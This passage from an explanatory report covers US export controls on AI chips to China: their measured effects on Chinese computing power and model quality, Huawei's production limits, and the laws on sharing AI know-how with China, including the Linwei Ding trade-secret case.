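| AI OVERWATCH Act | Included | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review other sales |
| Chip Security Act | Included | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips |
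| MATCH Act | Included in a softer form | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, with US controls if they don't |
| STOP Shells Act | Not among the three chip bills reported | Put the affiliates rule into statute |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Not among the three chip bills reported | Pay whistleblowers a share of fines |

The package would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld. BIS could no longer repeal its November rule without replacing it.

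If both chambers pass the bill, BIS will have to write the tracking rules, help negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan, and license more remote access. A defence authorisation act doesn't supply money, so BIS would have to pay the staff for this work from its ordinary budget, which Congress sets in a separate bill.

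## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI, and what have they cost?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the US controls, so every estimate of their effect involves some guesswork. The controls have almost certainly left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Their effect on Chinese models is less clear. In most independent tests in 2026, the best public Chinese models were about four to eight months behind American ones. The controls have also cost Nvidia more than $10 billion in sales, helped Huawei win its home market and provoked retaliation that led Washington to suspend one of its rules.

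Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls doesn't work well, because the policy kept changing. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. They could rent Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026, and smugglers brought in more. Chips also last for years, so a company can train a new model on hardware it bought before BIS restricted it.

Comparing China with the United States is an imperfect way to measure the effect of the controls, because American companies have spent heavily on data centres for unrelated reasons and Beijing has itself turned away American chips since 2025.

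### China's share of computing power

In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had about 10 per cent of the computing power but 18 per cent of the chips. The average chip that went to China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, which is what a limit on chip speed should produce. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, relying on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, yam News reported.

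Epoch AI has also estimated who owns the chips by dividing each manufacturer's sales among its customers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips, which add another 3 per cent in its middle estimate. The two methods roughly agree once smuggling is included.

Neither figure measures how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included rentals and estimated the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is a little over half of Epoch's estimate for Google. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated demand instead of supply and got almost the same number, but its author already knew the first result and called the method less precise.

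Some published shares measure something else. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that a Chinese engineer, Wu Hequan, put China at 21 per cent and the United States at 46 per cent of "global computing capacity", which could include ordinary servers as well as AI chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives US firms 96 per cent, but it classifies chips by who designed them, so an Nvidia chip in Beijing counts as American.

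By May 2026, Chinese companies had asked BIS to approve more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, which is the best clue to what China would have bought without restrictions. If most of these were H200s, they would have more than doubled China's total stock, as estimated by ChinaTalk. Some buyers probably asked for more than they needed, expecting BIS to cut their orders. Even so, demand on this scale suggests that lower spending by Chinese companies doesn't fully explain China's small share. Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortfall, since it let in only a fraction of the chips that BIS approved.

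### Is the gap between American and Huawei chips growing?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Both numbers can be checked against Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's plans.

Huawei's main new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of an H100. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 6.75 times that of the Ascend 950.

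The gap was smaller with Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C. Epoch's production totals imply that the 910C does about 0.8 times the work of an H100, which would make the B300 a little over four times as powerful as the 910C. McGuire's "about five" was therefore a fair description of the 2025 chips. The new chip is slower than the 910C because Huawei shrank its two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because large dies are more likely to contain a defect and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces more defects than TSMC.

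Nvidia's Rubin chips have a TPP of about 140,000 each, which is 17.5 times the Ascend 950's and matches Epoch's forecast for 2027. Nvidia planned to ship Vera Rubin racks in the second half of 2026, so the gap that McGuire predicted may have opened slightly early. It could narrow again in late 2027, when Huawei plans to double its chip's performance with the Ascend 960, which would leave Rubin about nine times as powerful. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, should widen the gap again, but its densest racks have reportedly been delayed to 2028. A 17-fold gap therefore looks about right for most of 2027 but may be too high by the end of the year.

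All these ratios measure arithmetic, which matters most for training. One version of the Ascend 950 reads its memory half as fast as a B300 does. If it costs half as much, as Epoch assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, so Huawei is much more competitive for running finished models, where memory speed matters more.

Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips across 16 racks. With 910Cs, it has a TPP of about 4.9 million, slightly more than a single Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips, but it takes up more floor space, uses more electricity and has more parts that can fail.

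### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The 2025 figure is four times what US officials had said Huawei could produce. Much of the difference comes from foreign parts, including the chiplets that TSMC made for Huawei under another company's name. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows that memory is now the tightest limit.

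| Chip | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects them to use up that stock in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

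Epoch explains the 2026 gap between Nvidia and Huawei as the product of two ratios. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the gap is nearly 200 to 1. Epoch expects Chinese memory makers to cut the first ratio to 11 by 2028 and Nvidia's better chips to raise the second to 9, which would leave a gap of about 100 to 1.

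The second ratio is hard for Huawei to reduce because SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC also has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

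Here the effect of the controls is fairly clear, since the United States and its allies restrict memory and lithography machines. The forecasts are less certain. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to make millions of Ascend dies a month, so a faster increase in Chinese memory production would quickly raise Huawei's output. Under Epoch's optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

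Satellite images give some idea of the shortage's effects. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing. It is one of the largest in China, yet they estimate its computing power at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

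### How far behind are Chinese models?

With so much less computing power, one might expect Chinese models to be years behind. Independent tests put the gap in months.

| Test | Chinese or open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, since 2023 | Best Chinese models, before Kimi K3 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| US government, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
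| US government, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| US government, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills only | About 4 months |
| British government, 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the American tests. It downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs the model on its own servers. It then uses a statistical method to estimate the model's ability from the tasks it solves and their difficulty. CAISI can then compare the model's release date with that of an American model of similar ability. CAISI (2026) used this approach for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June, was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

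The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. On problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80. Developers can't train for a test they haven't seen, and this one is still hard enough to separate the best models.

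The smallest published gaps deserve some caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. Three percentage points mean very little on a test where every leading model scores above 95, but could represent months of work on a harder test.

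The strongest case that China has caught up rests on Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and similar coding tasks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had cut the US lead to a couple of weeks, overturning the usual estimate of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

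Moonshot's own results were more mixed, with K3 beating Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that government testers found K3 well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. K3 probably narrowed the gap to weeks for some everyday work but left it at several months for exploiting software flaws, the skill that worries security officials most.

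None of these measures shows the gap widening since 2022. The British institute thought the gap had shrunk since the start of 2025, when it was six to ten months. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, who might otherwise have caught up or moved ahead, but there is no direct evidence that they would have.

### What the public gap leaves out

Most of these comparisons use publicly available models, so the gap looks smaller when an American company keeps its best model private for longer, even if Chinese models haven't improved. When CAISI tested models on building attacks from known software flaws, Anthropic's private model Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, against 38 for its public model Opus 4.8 and 21 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they probably hold back less because they compete for users by releasing models quickly.

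Following also takes fewer resources than leading. A follower can read published research, skip experiments that failed for others and train on the leading models' answers. How far it lags then depends partly on when American companies release their models, and less on how many chips it owns.

A company with few chips can train an excellent model and still be unable to serve it to many people. The China Telecom Research Institute predicted that China would process 100 quadrillion tokens, or small pieces of text, in 2026, according to Li. If the average model uses 40 billion weights for each token and the chips reach 30 per cent of their rated speed, that would take about 850,000 H100s running all year, or 30 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. Chips that are serving users are unavailable for training. The institute expects demand to grow about 350-fold by 2030,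 far faster than any forecast of Chinese chip production. More efficient models will absorb some of that growth, but a shortage of chips should hurt most in serving users, which model rankings don't measure.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million model

Both sides of the debate have used DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, as evidence. The company reported that the final training run took 2.79 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

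DeepSeek saved chip time on V3 mainly by doing less arithmetic. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta reported 30.8 million hours of H100 time for training it on a similar amount of text. Llama therefore used about eleven times as many weights per token as V3, and its training took about eleven times as much chip time.

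The $5.6 million is only part of the cost of creating V3. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and data. Buying the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each.

Critics of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek had built V3, a model close to the best American ones, with H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. They said scarcity had pushed DeepSeek's engineers to be efficient. Supporters replied that the H800 had all of the H100's arithmetic speed and was legal until October 2023. They concluded that BIS had set its first threshold badly, and that V3 was little evidence of what happens when China can't get good chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

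The supporters have the better argument about the hardware, and DeepSeek's later attempt to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips strengthens it. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The critics were still right that better methods can make up for many missing chips, at least for a developer that starts with a few thousand good ones.

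### What Chinese developers say

Chinese companies have complained about chip shortages for years, but in November 2026 their complaints became much more specific. Tencent said its next model would be late and that development would slow. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Alibaba said its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and not recover its previous pace until 2028, and that it would train its next model on Chinese chips.

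Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, and the new restrictions could delay the release into 2027. Both details come from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

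These statements are useful but limited evidence about the chip rules. One of the sources blamed part of Z.ai's delay on American companies' safeguards against copying their models' answers, which are separate from export controls. Moonshot's figure is a forecast, made a week after the remote-access rule took effect. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate shortages, which are a convenient excuse for a late model and may help persuade Beijing to let in more H200s. Alibaba's warning is more credible because a listed company hurts itself by telling investors that growth will slow.

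Prices also suggest that the controls are restricting China's access to chips. EconoTimes reports that controlled chips have become more expensive inside China. Outside China, the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. A barrier between Chinese buyers and foreign sellers should raise prices inside China and lower them elsewhere, although the 7 per cent fall could have other causes.

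### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the new licence requirement for the H20 had stopped $2.5 billion of shipments in one quarter and would cost it about $8 billion in the next. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for unusable stock.

Estimates of later losses depend on how many chips one assumes China would have bought. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips that Chinese companies requested would be worth about $100 billion, and the 880,000 that BIS approved about $26 billion. Beijing caused the loss of much of that $26 billion.

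When Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, it can replace a lost sale in China by selling the same production to an American buyer. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip because memory is scarce and expensive, which suggests it is still short of parts. The H20s were an exception because Nvidia had designed them for China and few other customers wanted them. The controls would cost more if demand elsewhere fell and left Nvidia with chips it couldn't sell.

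### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Before the controls, China's AI companies overwhelmingly bought from Nvidia because Huawei's chips were slower and harder to program. The controls gave them a reason to use Huawei's chips, and by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

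Critics think the lasting damage will be to Nvidia's advantage in software. When skilled developers have to use Huawei's chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, and better software attracts more developers. Epoch AI considers this plausible, though it says the process is at an early stage and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) thought the latest restrictions would limit access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

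Feith replied that China's drive for self-reliance is much older than the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 it made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan. The fund's later rounds give a rough test of whether the controls sped up this drive. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third, which came after the 2022 controls, was 69 per cent larger than the second. That looks like an existing policy speeding up, although US restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 may also have contributed.

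Government money only partly explains the change. For years Beijing had wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but AI developers had mostly ignored it. The controls gave private companies their own reason to buy them. Feith's reply is convincing about Beijing's intentions but less convincing about Alibaba's.

Selling more American chips now might not undo this. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei already can't meet demand because it lacks manufacturing equipment, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers anyway. Both points fit what happened with the H200. But the argument depends on the equipment and memory controls, which stop Huawei from supplying the customers that the chip controls give it. If China solves its manufacturing problems, Huawei will have a large home market to sell to.

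The American Action Forum compares the US controls with Western countries' joint restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those restrictions delayed the Soviet Union and its allies but did not stop them from getting the technology.

### Retaliation

China responded most directly to a chip rule in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after BIS announced its memory controls. Manufacturers use these materials in products such as chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition.

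Rare earths have given China more power. These metals go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines, and China processes most of the world's supply. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, not to a chip rule. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week that May because it ran short of magnets. In October, ten days after BIS issued its affiliates rule, China announced the much wider restrictions that led to the trade truce and the rule's suspension.

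The chip controls are only partly to blame for the dispute, since tariffs started this round. But China now knows that threatening to retaliate works, and American officials have to consider that before they issue any major new rule. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, named rare earths as a possible response to the November 2026 restrictions, according to EconoTimes.

When China cuts off mineral supplies, it takes a risk similar to the one the United States takes with chip controls. Each cutoff gives foreign companies and governments more reason to pay for mines and processing plants elsewhere. These take years to build, so for now the threat of a cutoff restrains American policy more than it harms China.

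## When is it already a crime to share AI know-how with China?

It is a crime for an American engineer to steal an employer's trade secrets for China or to knowingly break export rules, for example by sending controlled chip designs there without a licence. Most other help is legal. The engineer can publish research, release an AI model for anyone to download, or take a job building language models in Beijing, as long as the work involves no stolen secrets, controlled technology or forbidden customer. Only one US export rule has ever directly controlled AI models, and BIS never enforced it.

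| What the engineer does | Main law | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a paper, or releases a model they have the right to release | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Legal without a licence |
| Shows controlled processor designs to a Chinese colleague in California | EAR, deemed exports | Needs a licence |
| Emails an unpublished training method to a Chinese company on the Entity List | EAR, Entity List | Needs a licence |
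| Copies an employer's secret files to start a company in Shanghai | Economic Espionage Act | A crime |
| Repairs machines in an advanced chip factory for a Chinese employer | BIS's US-person rule | Needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Does AI work for Chinese military intelligence | BIS's US-person rule | Needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| Builds language models for an ordinary Chinese company from public knowledge | No general prohibition | Legal |

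### When an export violation becomes a crime

The *Penalties* section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual who wilfully breaks the export rules. It also covers attempts, conspiracies, and aiding and abetting, so someone who helps a colleague send controlled files to China faces the same maximum penalty as the sender. A convicted person forfeits any property used in the crime or earned from it, and BIS can ban them from exporting for up to ten years.

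The wilfulness requirement matters a great deal for know-how, because it is easy to share a controlled file by mistake. An engineer who didn't realise that the law restricted a file may have committed a civil violation, but not this crime. But prosecutors don't have to prove that the engineer had read the regulations. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), a case about the embargo on Iran, a federal appeals court held that the defendant had to know his conduct was unlawful, but didn't have to know that he needed a licence. Prosecutors therefore look for signs of concealment, such as false paperwork, or for a warning that the defendant ignored.

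Deemed exports have some limits. BIS's *Export* (2016), the regulation that defines them, covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A Chinese colleague in California can therefore run a controlled program without a licence but needs one to read its source code. The rule also exempts "protected individuals", such as refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirement it created for AI chips in 2022, but sharing design files for a fast processor can still require a licence because an older entry covers the technology for many advanced processors.

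### What researchers may publish

Published information is outside the EAR, so a researcher who posts a new training method online needs no licence, even if the Chinese military downloads it. The main exception is some encryption software. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research as "fundamental" if the researcher intends to publish it, even if no journal accepts it.

BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes research results from export controls if researchers in the field ordinarily publish results of that kind and the people doing the work haven't accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A company that sponsors a university project can still check a draft for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If the company can suppress the results for other commercial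 reasons, the exclusion doesn't apply until that restriction ends.

This matters more for AI than it did ten years ago, because leading developers now keep many of their methods secret. Once a company decides to keep a result private, the result becomes subject to the EAR. It doesn't necessarily need a licence, since the Commerce Control List has no general entry for ways of training language models. The company could usually send the method to an ordinary Chinese business without a licence, but not to Z.ai, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. If the company published the method, however, Z.ai could legally read it.

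There is some sense in treating publication more leniently than a private email, even though it looks absurd. Publication also informs American competitors and people working on defences, while a private email helps only the recipient. Requiring a licence to publish would raise serious free-speech problems.

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not the controlled information that researchers use to produce them. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma, and took project files on a trip to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the work was restricted. A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and he received four years in prison. His case fell under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons, but an AI professor who shared a sponsor's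 controlled data could violate the EAR in a similar way.

### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

Trade-secret law depends on the owner's consent, whereas export law depends on what the information is and where it is going. Google can share a secret with a Chinese partner if the export rules allow it, but a Google employee can't do so without the company's permission, even if the secret needs no export licence.

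Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on GPUs, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They would have been more useful for building a large AI data centre than for copying a finished model.

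While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors at first charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024. In February 2025 they divided the material into seven categories and charged each one twice, under different parts of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996:

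- Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. The thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and intend or know that the owner will be harmed.
- Economic espionage carries up to 15 years. The thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one.

Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Information meets that definition only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable partly because competitors don't have it. The defence argued that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law. The Wire China noted that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. They didn't have to,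 because taking or copying the files with the necessary intent is enough.

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

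Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and prosecutors said he planned to work with two state-controlled bodies. But most of this evidence dated from late 2023, months after he had uploaded the files. At a hearing, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer what Ding had intended that spring from his contacts in November, Courthouse News reported. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he said the evidence suggested only that Ding later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

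On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The reported fine is $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) but $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding has appealed.

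The sentence was far below the combined 70-year maximum for the seven theft counts. Light sentences aren't unusual for employees who take files but aren't working for a foreign government. Xiaolang Zhang, who took files from Apple's self-driving car project before joining a Chinese company, got 120 days in 2024. By contrast, a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, was sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets.

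In October 2026 the State Department also sanctioned five organisations connected with Ding. They were Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, sanctioned under a law signed in January 2023, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This probably affects MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, a small start-up whose founder is already facing prison.

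### The 2022 rule on Americans' work

An American who repairs a Japanese machine in a Chinese chip factory might export nothing, and the machine might be outside US jurisdiction. In October 2022, BIS therefore began to control the person's work instead of the machine. This is the closest existing precedent for restricting what Americans do for Chinese AI companies.

The rule applies to US persons, including US companies, citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone physically in the United States, such as a Chinese engineer visiting California. The version in force in August 2026 is in *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A US person needs a licence to deliver or service equipment and materials, even foreign ones, or to approve their delivery, if they know these will help make chips at an advanced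 factory in China owned by a Chinese company. For some types of chipmaking machine, the requirement applies whoever the buyer is. BIS normally refuses these licences.

ECRA lets BIS control Americans' activities only in certain areas, mainly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military and intelligence services. Chipmaking isn't one of them, so BIS justified controlling this work under ECRA by stating that it "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. Weapons designers do use supercomputers, and supercomputers use advanced chips, but the connection is remote for an engineer fixing a machine that makes phone processors.

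The exceptions make the rule narrower than it first appears:

- It doesn't cover clerical work, such as arranging transport or preparing invoices.
- It doesn't cover packaging and testing, as long as they leave the chip's technology level unchanged.
- It doesn't cover published information or fundamental research.
- It doesn't apply to Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer.

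Because of the last exception, an American employed by ASML can do work in a Chinese factory without the licence they would need to do it for SMIC. ASML's own exports remain subject to Dutch and US controls, so governments can still restrict the work through the company. A freelancer who also works for a Chinese company loses the exemption for that work.

Lawyers at first read the rule much more broadly. ArentFox Schiff told clients in *US Drops New Export Controls* that it would be "very difficult, if not impossible" for Americans to do engineering research or technical support for Chinese companies in chips, advanced computing and supercomputing. The current text focuses on people who approve, carry out or service deliveries. An American who designs circuits in Shanghai and has nothing to do with factory equipment may well fall outside it, but few engineers would want to test that, because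 a wilful violation can lead to prison.

Companies reacted within days. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the rule allowed. American equipment makers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and the Chinese equipment maker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work. The Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who all had to consider resigning, changing jobs or giving up their citizenship.

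Nobody has published a reliable count of how many left. Twitter posts that October greatly exaggerated the departures, claiming that every American in the industry had resigned overnight and paralysed it. Some of the most senior people stayed. Gerald Yin, who founded the equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, remained its chairman. Its 2024 annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen instead of an American one, and a control based on US citizenship doesn't apply to someone who has given it up.

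The departures don't appear to have crippled the industry. AMEC's revenue rose from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones by 2023. But Chinese factories had lost access to some foreign machines at the same time, so AMEC would probably have gained customers anyway. Its growth also doesn't show how much faster it might have developed if it had kept all its American engineers. The rule very likely caused some delay and certainly disrupted careers, but no one has separated its effect from that of the equipment controls.

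### What Americans can still do for Chinese AI

BIS has never written an equivalent rule for ordinary AI work. An American can join Moonshot or DeepSeek, help design its next model, and use what they know from published papers and general experience. They can't take a former employer's secrets, and they need a licence to pass on controlled technology. Advice on how to organise a research team or choose training data is generally legal if it is based on public knowledge.

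Military intelligence is a major exception. US persons need a licence for any contract, service or job that they know may benefit an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the Chinese armed forces. In May 2025 BIS warned that the requirement could cover helping to train an AI model for a Chinese company, if the US person knew that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The chipmaking rule has an exclusion for published information but this one doesn't, so a US person could break it by providing services that use only public knowledge.

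The rule still leaves out most of the Chinese military. BIS proposed in July 2024 to extend it to ordinary military and security customers, but the version in force two years later covered only military intelligence. The rule also depends on what the American knows. Someone who improves a general-purpose chatbot may not know whether an army unit will later download it, and American officials say that civilian and military work in China are hard to tell apart.

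Sanctions on other countries forbid much more. In 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher, spoke at a conference in North Korea about how the technology could help the country avoid sanctions. His supporters said he had told the audience little that it couldn't find online. But the sanctions forbid Americans to provide services to North Korea. Griffith pleaded guilty, and in 2022 he was sentenced to more than five years in prison. No comparable embargo applies to China, where an American can give a lecture on AI without asking permission.

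Companies use the same freedom. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. In 2015 four of its researchers there published ResNet, a way of building much deeper neural networks that developers worldwide, including Americans, then adopted. The laboratory also trained many people who went on to lead Chinese technology companies. The Hawley bill would forbid much of this work, which would affect both the research American developers use and the training of future leaders of Chinese companies.

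Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is legal for the same reason as publishing a paper. Chinese developers could get Meta's Llama models as soon as the public could. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early version. Meta said this broke its licence terms, which gave it a complaint against the researchers but didn't make the original release an export crime.

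### The control on closed models

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the only attempt to control models directly. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted published weights, as well as the weights of closed models weaker than the best published model.

BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to recreate. Other developers can often find a model's design in published papers or work it out themselves, but they can't get the weights without copying the file or repeating the training. A thief who copies them saves the whole cost of the final training run.

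A rough formula shows how high the threshold was:

Training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

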